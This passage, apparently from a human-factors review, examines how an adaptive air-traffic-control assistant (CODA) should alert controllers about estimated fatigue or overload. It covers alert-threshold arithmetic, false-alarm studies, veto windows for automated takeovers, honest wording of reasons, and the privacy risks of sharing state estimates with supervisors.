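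These recommendations mostly concern information about the flight or the AI's advice. None of the 43 requirements that Kirwan prints in full is specifically about whether operators should see an estimate of their own mental state. The closest requirement is that users should have access to the AI's picture of the situation, which would include the operator's state if the AI takes it into account.

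Kirwan includes a requirement to tell people what the system may monitor or record about them, such as their speech, gestures, brain activity or eye movements. CODA's detail panel could show where a particular reading came from, but controllers may never open it, and they should know about the monitoring before they start work.

HAIKU's simulations also give some evidence of how much detail people use. FOCUS, the HAIKU cockpit assistant mentioned earlier, helps a pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the important instruments. In its first simulation, the five pilots did not use the supporting information on a separate tablet because they were dealing with an emergency, and they found the red highlighting too strong. In the control tower, where controllers had little time to accept or reject advice on the order of landings and takeoffs, one line of explanation was usually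 enough. A third assistant, which helps crews choose another airport, gave much more explanation, and pilots found the detail helpful when they did not know the airports.

The explanations in these simulations were about aircraft and airports, but controllers would be under similar time pressure when shown a reading of their own mental state. Overloaded controllers are unlikely to open a panel to find out why the software rated them as overloaded, so the alert has to make sense without that explanation. They might open the panel after traffic eases, or during a quiet shift if the reading concerns fatigue.

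Some assistants use more than one level of alert. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, from the German aerospace centre DLR, describes tests of DARWIN, a European cockpit assistant. When the tests simulated a drowsy pilot, DARWIN gave several levels of alert and took over tasks from the pilot. Simulated incapacitation triggered an emergency automatic landing. Separate levels are useful here because a drowsy pilot can still respond to a warning, while an incapacitated one cannot. CODA's controllers asked for a single word, and a second level would be worth adding only if it called for a different response.

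## When is a state alert worth the interruption?

Even a one-word alert interrupts the controller, so the designer has to choose how likely fatigue or overload must be before the software sends one.

### A threshold for alerts

Let p be the probability that the controller is in the state that the alert names. A true alert gains B, the improvement that comes from the controller doing something they would not otherwise have done. A false alert costs F, for example through an unnecessary break or less trust in later alerts. Every alert, true or false, also costs I, the attention it takes to notice and read it. The expected gain from sending an alert is:

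pB − (1 − p)F − I

Sending nothing gains nothing, so the alert is worthwhile when this sum is above zero, which means:

p > (F + I) / (B + F)

If B is 10, F is 3 and I is 1, the threshold is 4/13, or 0.31. If heavy traffic raises I to 4, the threshold rises to 7/13, or 0.54. These values, like the others in the table, are illustrative and in an arbitrary unit.

| Situation | B | F | I | Alert if p exceeds |
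|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, controller can ask for a break | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Heavy load, same benefit | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.54 |
| Heavy load, twice the benefit | 20 | 3 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Light load, assistant has already taken over tasks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Heavy load, assistant has already taken over tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 | Never |
| Controller can do nothing about it | 0 | 3 | 1 | Never |

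The formula gives a threshold above 1 whenever B is smaller than I, as in the "never" rows. No probability can reach that threshold, so even a perfect sensor would not make the alert worth sending. For example, if no relief controller is available and the traffic can't wait, telling a controller that they are tired only takes up their attention.

If the assistant can relieve the controller without waiting for a reply, most of the benefit comes from the relief, and B is only what the message adds. The assistant must still show which tasks it has taken, but that is a separate message and usually more useful than "you are overloaded".

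Overload increases both the controller's need for help and the disruption an alert causes. When I goes from 1 to 4, B has to roughly double to keep the threshold the same. B may not rise that much, because an overloaded controller has little time to act on the alert.

Zhou and Liao propose the opposite adjustment for alerts about building-site hazards, lowering the alert threshold when an inspector's EEG suggests poor performance. This fits the same formula, since an inspector who is overlooking hazards gains more from each alert. But a hazard alert gives the inspector new information, while an overload alert mostly repeats what a busy operator already knows.

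### Information that changes no decision

This way of thinking about displays owes much to work on the Space Shuttle. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes a system for the NASA flight engineers who monitored the Shuttle's propulsion from Houston. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean. Their screens were so cluttered that reviewing them could delay the decision.

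Horvitz and Barry calculated the net value of adding an item of information e to the information E already on the screen:

net value = EU(best decision with E and e, after reading both) − EU(best decision with E alone, made sooner)

EU stands for expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The computer calculates both terms from all its data, including data it doesn't show. If e would not change the decision, it has no value, or negative value if the delay from reading it does any harm. This case is the "do nothing" row of the table.

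The first version of the calculation assumes an expert who always draws the right conclusion. A second version uses a model of how a trainee would respond, so it can also include the harm done when an item prompts the wrong action. In the simple rule for state alerts, B stands for the better decision, I for the delay and F for the wrong action. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but they give no measurements of whether its display methods improved decisions.

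*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) applied similar reasoning to email. The software used a person's calendar, their typing and the sound in the room to estimate what they were attending to, then averaged the disruption from an interruption over the possibilities. It compared this with the benefit of learning about a message now instead of when they would next have checked anyway. Even an accurate state alert is therefore worth less to a controller who already knows they are tired.

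An email's urgency has little to do with how busy its recipient is, but for a state alert, an estimate of the controller's workload would help determine both p and I. If the software wrongly rates a calm controller as overloaded, it overestimates both the need for an alert and the disruption it would cause, so the two errors partly cancel out.

### Rare states and false alerts

The p in the rule is the chance that an alert is true, which can be much lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose a controller is fatigued in 5% of checks. The detector catches 85% of those cases (its sensitivity) and gives no alert in 90% of the others (its specificity). In 2,000 checks, the 100 cases of fatigue produce 85 true alerts and the other 1,900 checks produce 190 false ones. Only 85 of the 275 alerts, or 31%, are true.

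That just meets the threshold for light load and is far below the one for heavy load. If the software checked once a minute, the controller would get about eight alerts an hour, nearly six of them false. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a good detector gives mostly false warnings.

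One way to reduce false alerts is to require two positive readings before sending an alert. If the readings are independent, false alerts fall to a tenth, but the detector also misses more real cases. The last row of the table shows the results if, instead, half of the false positives and 95% of the true positives repeat on the second reading.

| Rule (2,000 checks, 100 real cases) | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Cases missed |
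|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive reading | 85 | 190 | 31% | 15 |
| Two independent readings | 72 | 19 | 79% | 28 |
| Two related readings | 81 | 95 | 46% | 19 |

Successive physiological readings are not independent, because a loose electrode or an unusual resting heart rate can distort both in the same way. CODA's overlapping forecast windows would have a similar effect. Most of the improvement in the second row could disappear in practice. A different kind of evidence, such as slower responses to pilots, would probably be a better second reading than another minute of EEG.

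Better specificity would help more than better sensitivity. With sensitivity still at 85%, the detector would need a specificity of about 96% for its alerts to meet the heavy-load threshold of 0.54. The designer could instead limit alerts to periods when the state is more common. If controllers are fatigued in 20% of checks late in a night shift, 68% of the original detector's alerts are correct, and it still detects 85% of the cases that occur then. However, the system would miss fatigue earlier in the shift.

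### How people respond to unreliable alerts

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested alarms of about this quality. In four experiments, 256 students responded to alarms in a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The detector was equally good throughout, but the researchers varied how often faults occurred, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

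In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Among the 35 people for whom half or fewer were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, a pattern known as the "cry-wolf" effect. Ignoring them was reasonable for anyone whose alarms were mostly false, since the experiment penalised responding to a false alarm and missing a fault equally.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm, which took about eight seconds. They ignored very few alarms, and checked almost all of them even when 90% were false. Checking left less time for their other task, and they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the same conditions of the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. Adding a third task brought back some of the cry-wolf effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, three of 12 participants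 ignored more than 90% of all alarms. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 aircraft conflict alerts at US facilities. They estimated that 81–87% were "nuisance alerts", which were correct under the software's rules but gave the controller no useful information. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they acted before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive to important ones.

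Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used data on 495 conflict alerts to test whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them later. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later.

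False alerts can be a burden even when controllers handle them safely. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system over 11 months and found that 313 were false. In most cases the software had mistaken two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said the alerts reduced their situation awareness. Seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many, although the system produced only about one a day. None of the false alerts led to an incident.

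The American data do not show that controllers will also cope with false fatigue alerts. Controllers can check a conflict alert against the radar, and they have often seen the problem already. A fatigue alert is much harder to check, because their own sense of how tired they are is unreliable and CODA's proposed detail panel would show more output from the same sensors. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment is therefore the closer comparison, and many of its participants stopped responding.

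Nuisance alerts are also likely to be common. If a controller at the end of a night shift already knows they are tired, even a true alert has little benefit. Designers who measure only whether alerts are true will miss this problem, so they should also ask controllers whether they learned anything new from an alert.

### Graded alerts

A system can use several alert levels to show how likely a problem is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such "likelihood alarms" with people who were tracking a target while monitoring a display of numbers. They found that the extra information could help people divide their attention and did not necessarily demand more of it.

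Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarms with different numbers of levels, including a green "normal" light. The 44 participants could not check the alarms. Each saw 68 alerts in 100 trials from an equally sensitive detector:

| System | Alert | Share true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
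| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not fall significantly. Graded alerts would therefore do more to prevent needless breaks than to catch tired controllers whom a simple alert would miss. However, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three alert levels over two in a cockpit traffic display.

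Participants whose alarm had four levels treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a simple alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. This supports having a state alert interrupt controllers only for strong signs of fatigue, instead of adding a "POSSIBLE FATIGUE" level that they might soon learn to ignore.

### Timing and wording under load

When an alert would be very disruptive, the system can wait for a less disruptive moment. Horvitz and colleagues weigh the reduction in disruption against the harm done by the delay. Suppose the controller is certainly in the state, and the disruption from an alert would be 4 now but 1 during a lull in five minutes. Waiting reduces the disruption by 3. If the alert's benefit falls by 0.2 per minute, as it might for slowly building fatigue, waiting loses only 1 and is worthwhile. If the benefit falls by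 2 per minute, as it might for overload, waiting loses 10, the entire benefit in the earlier example.

A fatigue alert can often wait for a quiet moment, but an overload alert usually can't, because by the time the operator is free to read it, the overload has ended. This is a good reason to respond to overload by reducing the operator's work instead of sending an alert.

Repeated alerts need a separate rule. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a "snooze" function for conflict alerts, which brings back a suppressed alert only if further conditions are met. Similarly, once a controller has acknowledged a fatigue alert, the system could hold back another until estimated fatigue worsens or a planned break does not happen.

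Linking a message to an available action also helps with timing. In Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, Swedish controllers tried two versions of an assistant and found that one gave too much detail and the other gave the wrong details. They then helped design a third, which monitors a flight that can't yet take a direct route and notifies the controller when the route becomes free of restricted areas. The wait can last 30 minutes, and the controller then needs about ten seconds to check for conflicts. A fatigue alert could similarly wait until a relief controller is available, if the delay is safe.

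Shorter alerts are less disruptive if the operator can fill in what they leave out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones with the help of spoken alerts. One assistant described every problem in full, in the order they arose. The other adapted its alerts to what the listener had learned in a briefing, and might say only "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with a particular drone's battery. A full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long to say as a shortened one.

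People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the second assistant, they detected more problems, and sooner, without reporting greater mental demand. That assistant also chose which problems to mention and when, so brevity may explain only part of the improvement. The improvement was largest when people had been told least beforehand, because the assistant used the time it saved to mention problems they didn't know about. The single word "FATIGUE" can work in the same way if controllers have learned in training what it means and what to do.

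A shorter message takes less time to hear, but one that is too short can prompt the wrong response. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) modelled this trade-off for spoken instructions. They assumed about 0.3 seconds per word, so a ten-word message would take three seconds, plus reaction time. Their method chose the length and timing of each message, and raised success rates by more than 40% compared with methods that did not account for delays. But the listeners were simulated, and a language model estimated how quickly they would understand each word, so the result is weak evidence of how much real operators would gain.

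The position of a message matters too. In *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (2026), people wearing mixed-reality headsets reported lower workload (p = 0.041) and less frustration (p = 0.004) when the system positioned notifications according to urgency. One participant still preferred to review every notification to avoid missing an urgent one. Marsman and colleagues similarly recommend that CODA order and colour-code its notifications by priority. This suggests showing non-urgent fatigue alerts unobtrusively at the edge of the display. Speech would be a poor choice for most state alerts because controllers need to hear pilots.

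## What can the operator do with the information?

A state alert takes up the controller's attention, so it is worth showing only if the controller can act on it, for example by asking for a break or passing routine work to the assistant.

Pilots may check the system more when they can see what it is doing but can't stop it. In some sessions of the US Army experiment with 24 aviators, pilots had a panel showing the workload calculation but could neither refuse nor reverse the software's changes. In these sessions, according to Vogl and colleagues' figures, pilots kept about 33% of their gaze on the fuel task while the software was running it, compared with 14% when they had the same panel and made the decisions themselves, and 18% when the software imposed changes without the panel. However, the interaction between the panel and imposed changes was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

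### Five questions for each message

CODA's designers tied each message to a change in who does what. Veyrié and colleagues organise the messages around five questions, drawn from the workshops, that a controller might ask. The table applies these questions to an invented case in which the assistant could handle a new transponder code for Flight 123.

| Question | Proactive-Light | Proactive-Strong |
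|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The assistant offers to take a task | The assistant is about to take a task |
| Which flight or task? | Flight 123, new transponder code | Flight 123, new transponder code |
| Why now? | Traffic is rising | Traffic is rising, and perhaps something about the controller |
| What happens next? | Nothing, unless the controller approves | The assistant takes the task in 15 seconds |
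| What can I do? | Approve or reject | Veto, or take the task back later |

The notice on the screen gives only a brief reason, and the controller can open a panel for more. Controllers in the final workshop complained that they could not see what the assistant was doing, and said they needed to know what each task code meant. Veyrié and colleagues therefore want controllers to be able to click a code to see its meaning and a short description of what the assistant will change and when. The controllers also suggested putting a CODA symbol next to any value the assistant had changed. Someone who returns to a flight ten minutes later could then tell where the new value came from.

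### One task in two modes

CODA's screen shows each flight as a card in either the controller's column or the assistant's, beside a timeline of coming work. If Flight 123 needs its new code within a few minutes, the software must first check that the assistant is allowed to help. The assistant is not allowed to help with any flight in a suspected conflict.

In Proactive-Light, the card moves to a position between the two columns. If the controller approves the offer, the card moves to the assistant's column. If the controller rejects it or does nothing, the task stays where it was.

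In Proactive-Strong, the assistant announces that it is taking the task, and a countdown starts. During this countdown, called the veto window, the controller can cancel the action. A veto returns the card to the controller's column, and the software logs the veto. If the controller does nothing, the assistant gets the task.

The controller can take the task back until the commit point, when the assistant starts carrying it out. After that, taking it back makes the controller responsible for the task again but doesn't undo anything, so the controller has to correct any mistake through normal procedures, for instance by giving the pilot another code. In the prototype, a takeover only changes who owns the task on the screen, so the designers of a working assistant would have to define a commit point for each kind of task. For a code change, it might be when the instruction goes out to the pilot,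 and for a handover, when the next sector receives the proposal.

If a controller is too busy to look at the screen, they keep the task in Proactive-Light, but the assistant takes it over in Proactive-Strong. A controller who missed the change of mode could assume that an ignored offer has lapsed when the assistant is already acting on it. The notice should therefore show what will happen without a response, so that the controller doesn't have to remember the mode.

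Veyrié and colleagues are inconsistent about when the card moves in Proactive-Strong. In their list of questions, a task moves to the assistant after a grace period. In their description of a prototype screen, the system takes over flights automatically and the controller cancels by reassigning them. It would be safer to keep the task with the controller until the countdown ends, because otherwise the controller and the assistant could each leave it to the other during those seconds.

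Controllers will sometimes refuse for good reasons that the software can't detect. They may be waiting for a pilot to read back an instruction, or delaying an instruction so they can still change the order of arrivals. They may also have an unfinished arrangement with the next sector, or expect two aircraft to interact although no conflict is visible yet. Refusing has to be quick because the controller is already busy with the flight in all these cases. Veyrié and colleagues suggest letting the controller take back all tasks for one flight, or all tasks of one type, with a single action.

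### From no override to a veto

CODA originally gave the operator less control. In their early guidelines, Marsman and colleagues assumed "for the time being" that the controller could not override or customise the system. The guidelines included an undo function, but its purpose was to correct accidental entries. They also gave the controller final authority over managing conflicts, but this was a task the assistant was not supposed to perform.

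Under that assumption, a message about a takeover could only have informed the controller, much as the panel did in the Army sessions with imposed changes. The workshops led to a design in which the controller could also respond. In July 2024, participants stressed that controllers needed an explicit way to cancel what the assistant started, and in October they also asked to be able to take tasks back later. In the version published in 2026, the controller can approve, reject, veto, take back a task or return to Manual mode.

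### How long does a controller need to object?

In October 2024, controllers reviewed a design that gave them 5 seconds to veto a takeover. They called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a controller is busy with a radio exchange that lasts 12 seconds, and then needs two seconds to read the notice and press a button to object. If the notice appears at a random moment during the exchange, a five-second window is long enough in only a quarter of cases, a ten-second window in two-thirds, and a 15-second window in all of them. The durations are invented, but Proactive-Strong is meant for controllers with little spare capacity, who are especially likely to be busy when a notice appears.

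A longer window delays the help by a few seconds, which hardly matters if the task is due in three minutes. The controllers also suggested that they should be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant starts it. The exact length of the window is then less important, because the countdown sets only the minimum notice. If the assistant announces a task three minutes before starting it, the controller has three minutes to object. If a task is too urgent for even 15 seconds' notice, the assistant should leave it with the controller.

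These durations come from two people's reactions to a prototype in a meeting. A simulator trial could record how long controllers take to veto a takeover in heavy traffic, and how many of their vetoes come too late.

### Five to six minutes of preview

Fifteen seconds is enough to stop one action, but not to plan around a change in the division of work. The workshop controllers wanted a time bar that used colours to show the automation mode over five to six minutes of the past and future. They explained that a change affects their strategy about five minutes ahead, and that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". A controller who knows that routine calls will soon go to the assistant can leave them alone rather than rearrange other work to fit them in.

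A five-minute preview can be wrong because the mode depends on whether the combined score stays above its threshold for long enough, which nobody can know that far in advance. A controller who plans on help that never arrives may be worse off than one who expected none. Marsman and colleagues ask for two kinds of notice, one for an imminent change and one for the likely next mode. The time bar should distinguish them, for example with solid and pale colours.

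Previews of Proactive-Strong would be the least dependable, because that mode also requires a confident reading of the controller's state, and stress is harder to predict than the traffic entering the sector in five minutes. A cautious design could use the time bar to show the expected traffic and the offers likely to result, and announce Proactive-Strong only when the change is close. The controller needs as much notice of a drop in assistance as of an increase, because the returning tasks will have to fit into the plan.

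### "Traffic is rising" or "you are tired"?

In Veyrié and colleagues' worked example of rising traffic, the assistant is allowed to act without asking only because it has a reliable reading of the controller's state. But the reason it gives is "predicted traffic and task load high", which explains why help is useful but not why the assistant has stopped asking.

Other parts of the design are more open about the controller's mental state. The list of five questions allows the reason to include a cue about the controller's readiness if the reading is reliable. The log and the triangle can also show that mental state played a part, so a controller could read a message about traffic while the triangle's "Neuro" corner stands out most.

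There is a good case for being tactful and mentioning the rising traffic rather than the controller's fatigue. The controller can check the traffic on the radar, and knowing that it is rising helps them prepare. A fatigue reading is harder to check, may be wrong, and would appear when the controller has little time to think about it. A human planner who takes a call for a struggling colleague would probably just say "I'll get that" and leave any talk of tiredness for later.

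One argument for candour is that the controller remains answerable for the flight and has to be able to predict the assistant. A controller who believes that traffic alone triggers takeovers will expect them in every rush, and will be puzzled to get only offers after a break. Controllers also can't dispute a wrong reading of their state if they don't know the assistant used it. A tired controller who is told only about traffic gets no prompt to ask for relief. If controllers later discover from the log that the assistant was responding to their condition, they may doubt its other explanations too.

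A useful test is whether the assistant would have done the same thing without the reading:

| What led to the action | Is "traffic is rising" enough? | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic alone would have led to the same offer | Yes | "Traffic rising" |
| Traffic justified an offer, and the state estimate allowed a takeover | No, because it leaves out why the assistant isn't asking | "Traffic rising, spare capacity low" |
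| The state estimate alone, in light traffic | No, because it is untrue | "Fatigue likely" |

The wording in the second row is a reasonable compromise. It includes the state estimate but describes the controller's capacity for more work, which is what matters for the takeover, instead of judging their condition. It is also less likely to be wrong than "you are tired", because CODA's mental-state index combines fatigue with several other states. The controller can look up the details afterwards.

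Another option is to explain in training that Proactive-Strong always depends on a reading of the controller's state. The message could then stay short, because the mode's name would convey part of the reason. Controllers would have to remember the rule under pressure, but this is still more honest than letting them believe that the mode depends only on traffic. CODA's researchers have not compared these wordings with controllers, so it is unclear how much the tactful version would spare them or how much the candid one would distract them.

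### Are short reasons enough?

CODA's messages are short because the workshop controllers wanted selective information and did not ask for fuller explanations. Veyrié and colleagues do not claim that this format improves understanding or trust. Experiments on other systems give some idea of whether more explanation helps or hinders.

The Army experiment seems at first to favour saying little. Its panel plotted the pilot's estimated workload over the past ten seconds and the next five, together with the limits at which the software would act. It also let pilots adjust, to some extent, how the software made its decisions. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, based on a combined test of ten measures (p = 0.002). They recommend hiding it by default and making it available on demand. But their averages, from one ten-minute session per pilot in each condition, don't fit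 the conclusion about workload:

| Measure | Imposed, no panel | Imposed, panel | Pilot decides, no panel | Pilot decides, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (0–100) | 63.8 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Understanding of the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

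Pilots' workload ratings hardly changed with the panel. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly when tested individually. These were multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload, which may be why an improvement looked like a drawback. They also report that pilots anticipated events better without the panel, although the averages show the opposite.

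The panel's one clear drawback was that pilots understood the situation less well with it (p = 0.006). Most of this loss occurred when the software imposed changes, and little occurred when pilots decided for themselves. This supports giving the operator a choice along with the information. It is weaker evidence about CODA's messages, because a moving graph of workload is very different from a few words about one task.

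Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a fuller explanation with 11 expert controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. The experts were mostly instructors at ENAC and had 15 years' experience on average. In a simulator, software proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. The basic version showed only the proposed routes, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The fuller version added a map of the alternatives the software had explored, with safe route changes in green and unsafe ones in red. Each person tried both versions in random order, with a warm-up before each.

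An EEG measure of workload was lower with the map (p = 0.034), but the effect was small, accounting for under 2% of the variation. It was about the same for experts and students. Participants were also more willing to use the version with the map (p = 0.048), but they did not think it would help their work more. In interviews, students generally preferred the map, while experts favoured the plain version, worrying that the map would clutter the screen and hide important information. Both groups thought the tools would be most useful on demand, in complex or busy situations.

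The experts' preference for less detail therefore does not reliably show what takes them more effort. CODA's case for short reasons rests mainly on what a few experts from the same school said they wanted, so they too might have coped well with more detail. But Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately anyone resolved the conflicts, so less effort may not have meant better decisions. Their map also helped people judge a difficult solution with several alternatives, whereas a controller deciding whether to pass on a transponder code has much less to work out.

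*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that compared different amounts of information about what an automated system was doing and why. It found a similar pattern across several fields, though about half the experiments were military and only two concerned civil aviation. When people responded to proposals, as in Proactive-Light, or supervised a system, as in Proactive-Strong, more information tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

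The form of an explanation may matter more than its length. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), people managing uncrewed vehicles made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload when the system showed more of its reasoning. The researchers think this was because they used icons and graphics, while most earlier studies used text. For CODA, this suggests marking the reason on the flight's card with a familiar symbol and using words only for what a symbol can't convey.

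Offering detail on demand, as CODA does, keeps the screen clear but may not improve decisions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 80% of the time. When participants could choose how much of the reasoning to see, they asked for the detailed version on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display, whether simple or detailed. The fixed detailed display did not improve accuracy in these experiments either, although it did when the researchers pooled the results with those of their earlier studies. This is another reason CODA's notices have to make sense on their own.

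Confidence figures are a good candidate for the panel. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which labelling the system's advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not help people use it correctly, while showing the system's reasoning did.

Better explanations can also make people depend more on the system. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that showing more about the automation greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also increased people's dependence on it. This is a particular concern in Proactive-Strong, where a mistaken takeover goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it. A persuasive reason could lead a busy controller to let it through. CODA's designers could test this by including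 takeovers that controllers should veto, and comparing how many they do veto when the message gives no reason, a short one or a detailed one.

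## Who else should see the estimate?

The controllers in CODA's final workshop wanted little state information on their own screens, but Veyrié and colleagues report that the group proposed an "alert to the supervisor" when a controller is overloaded or tired. The team turned this into a requirement for a separate alert channel. A supervisor can split a sector or send a relief controller, which a busy controller can't do alone. But the supervisor may also influence the controller's career.

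An estimate can go to four recipients, and each can do something different with it:

| Recipient | What it makes possible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The adaptive system | Changing the assistance within seconds | The wrong change, or a change that reveals the controller's state to others |
| The operator | Asking for a break, passing on work | Distraction, worry, false reassurance |
| A colleague or supervisor | Taking over work, splitting the sector, sending relief | Embarrassment, pressure to look alert |
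| The employer's records | Finding rosters that tire people out | Discipline, loss of pay or licence |

Designers can choose these recipients separately, but information given to one can leak to another. A planner who can see the executive's screen can infer strain from the automation mode, just as the executive can. CODA's log of mode changes is meant to explain the automation, but it could also become a record of the days when an operator was under strain.

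Moving work between people reveals even more. In one scenario in SESAR 3 JU's concept document, the assistant may give routine tasks to controllers under stress and more complex ones to colleagues with spare capacity. It then tells the team that it did so because of the cognitive load of those involved. A controller who receives a difficult task with that explanation learns that a colleague is struggling.

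### The case for telling a supervisor

The main argument for showing the estimate to a supervisor is that the supervisor can find someone to take the sector when a tired controller can't leave it. A forecast is especially useful because a second controller needs time to take over part of the airspace.

A supervisor may also judge better than the operator when it is time to stop. In the American truck simulator study, no driver stopped to rest, and the feedback seemed to make drivers feel more alert than they were. Controllers may carry on for other reasons, such as not wanting to burden a colleague.

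Sharing estimates between equals has some experimental support, since pairs using the Crew Workload Manager corrected workload imbalances sooner. But each person in that experiment saw both readings, whereas a supervisor sees the controller's reading without sharing their own.

Supervisors would need a stricter alert threshold than controllers because they watch more people. With ten controllers, the fatigue detector in the earlier example would give more than 80 alerts an hour, 57 of them false, and a supervisor would soon stop reading them. Sending one alert per episode, and only after the state has lasted for some time, would make the number manageable.

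### A trial in security operations centres

Thales, a French defence and technology company, has tried a tool that gives supervisors this kind of information. In late 2021, de Groot, de Heer and colleagues tested it with four people in security operations centres (*Evaluation of Real-Time Assessment of Human Operator Workload*, 2022). One worked in Oslo's town hall and three worked in Padova, one in a cybersecurity centre and two in a room that monitors surveillance cameras.

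The researchers asked the cities and their operators how they felt about different sensors and about providing personal psychological data. Based on the answers, they chose a headband that records EEG and pulse. Each operator completed calibration tasks, which took about four hours in Oslo, so the software could build a personal model. The software then rated the operator's mental, emotional and physical workload as low, medium or high, and showed an alert on a dashboard when a rating differed from earlier ones. In the camera room, the supervisor could open the dashboard and step in if someone had too much or too little to do.

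Operators and supervisors found the headband comfortable and the dashboard easy to use, and they thought the ratings made sense for the situation. De Groot and colleagues conclude that the tool "clearly showed operational value".

This is weak evidence that staff would accept such a tool. The researchers disclose that they built it themselves, and they give no measurements of its accuracy or its effect on the work. During the test, the cybersecurity operator was using a laptop but not assessing cyber risks. Supervisors joined the discussions at both Padova centres, so operators might have had to voice any doubts in front of their boss. Wearing a headband for a short test is also very different from wearing one on every shift.

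De Groot and colleagues' most useful finding was that the centres needed new procedures for helping operators whose workload was harming their performance. Air traffic control is better prepared, because splitting sectors is already part of a supervisor's job.

### The case against

Controllers need a licence and a medical certificate to work, so a record of high stress readings could threaten their livelihood, even if nobody intended this when introducing the sensors. An employer might use the readings to decide who gets a promotion or the better-paid shifts. After an incident, a lawyer might ask why a controller whose readings showed fatigue was still working.

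People who expect such consequences will try to look alert. A tired controller might move about more, drink coffee before an expected measurement, or turn down a break to avoid confirming the reading. The software would then measure how well people hide their fatigue. Monitoring may also add to the strain it is meant to detect. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work.

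Others will refuse to wear sensors, or let them come loose. If a detector catches 85% of fatigue cases but 40% of controllers don't wear it, it catches only 51% of all cases (0.85 × 0.6), assuming wearers and non-wearers are fatigued equally often. The figure could be lower, because people who often work tired have the most reason to refuse.

Career consequences also raise the earlier threshold for sending an alert, (F + I) / (B + F), because they increase F, the harm of a false alert. Suppose the benefit B is 20 and the interruption I is 1. If a false alert leads only to an unnecessary break, F might be 5, making the threshold 6/25, or 0.24. If it also leaves a mark on the controller's record, F might be 40, making the threshold 41/60, or 0.68. An alert that is right half the time is worth sending in the first case but not in the second. These numbers are invented, but they show that protecting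 controllers from misuse is also good for safety, because it lets a supervisor act on weaker evidence.

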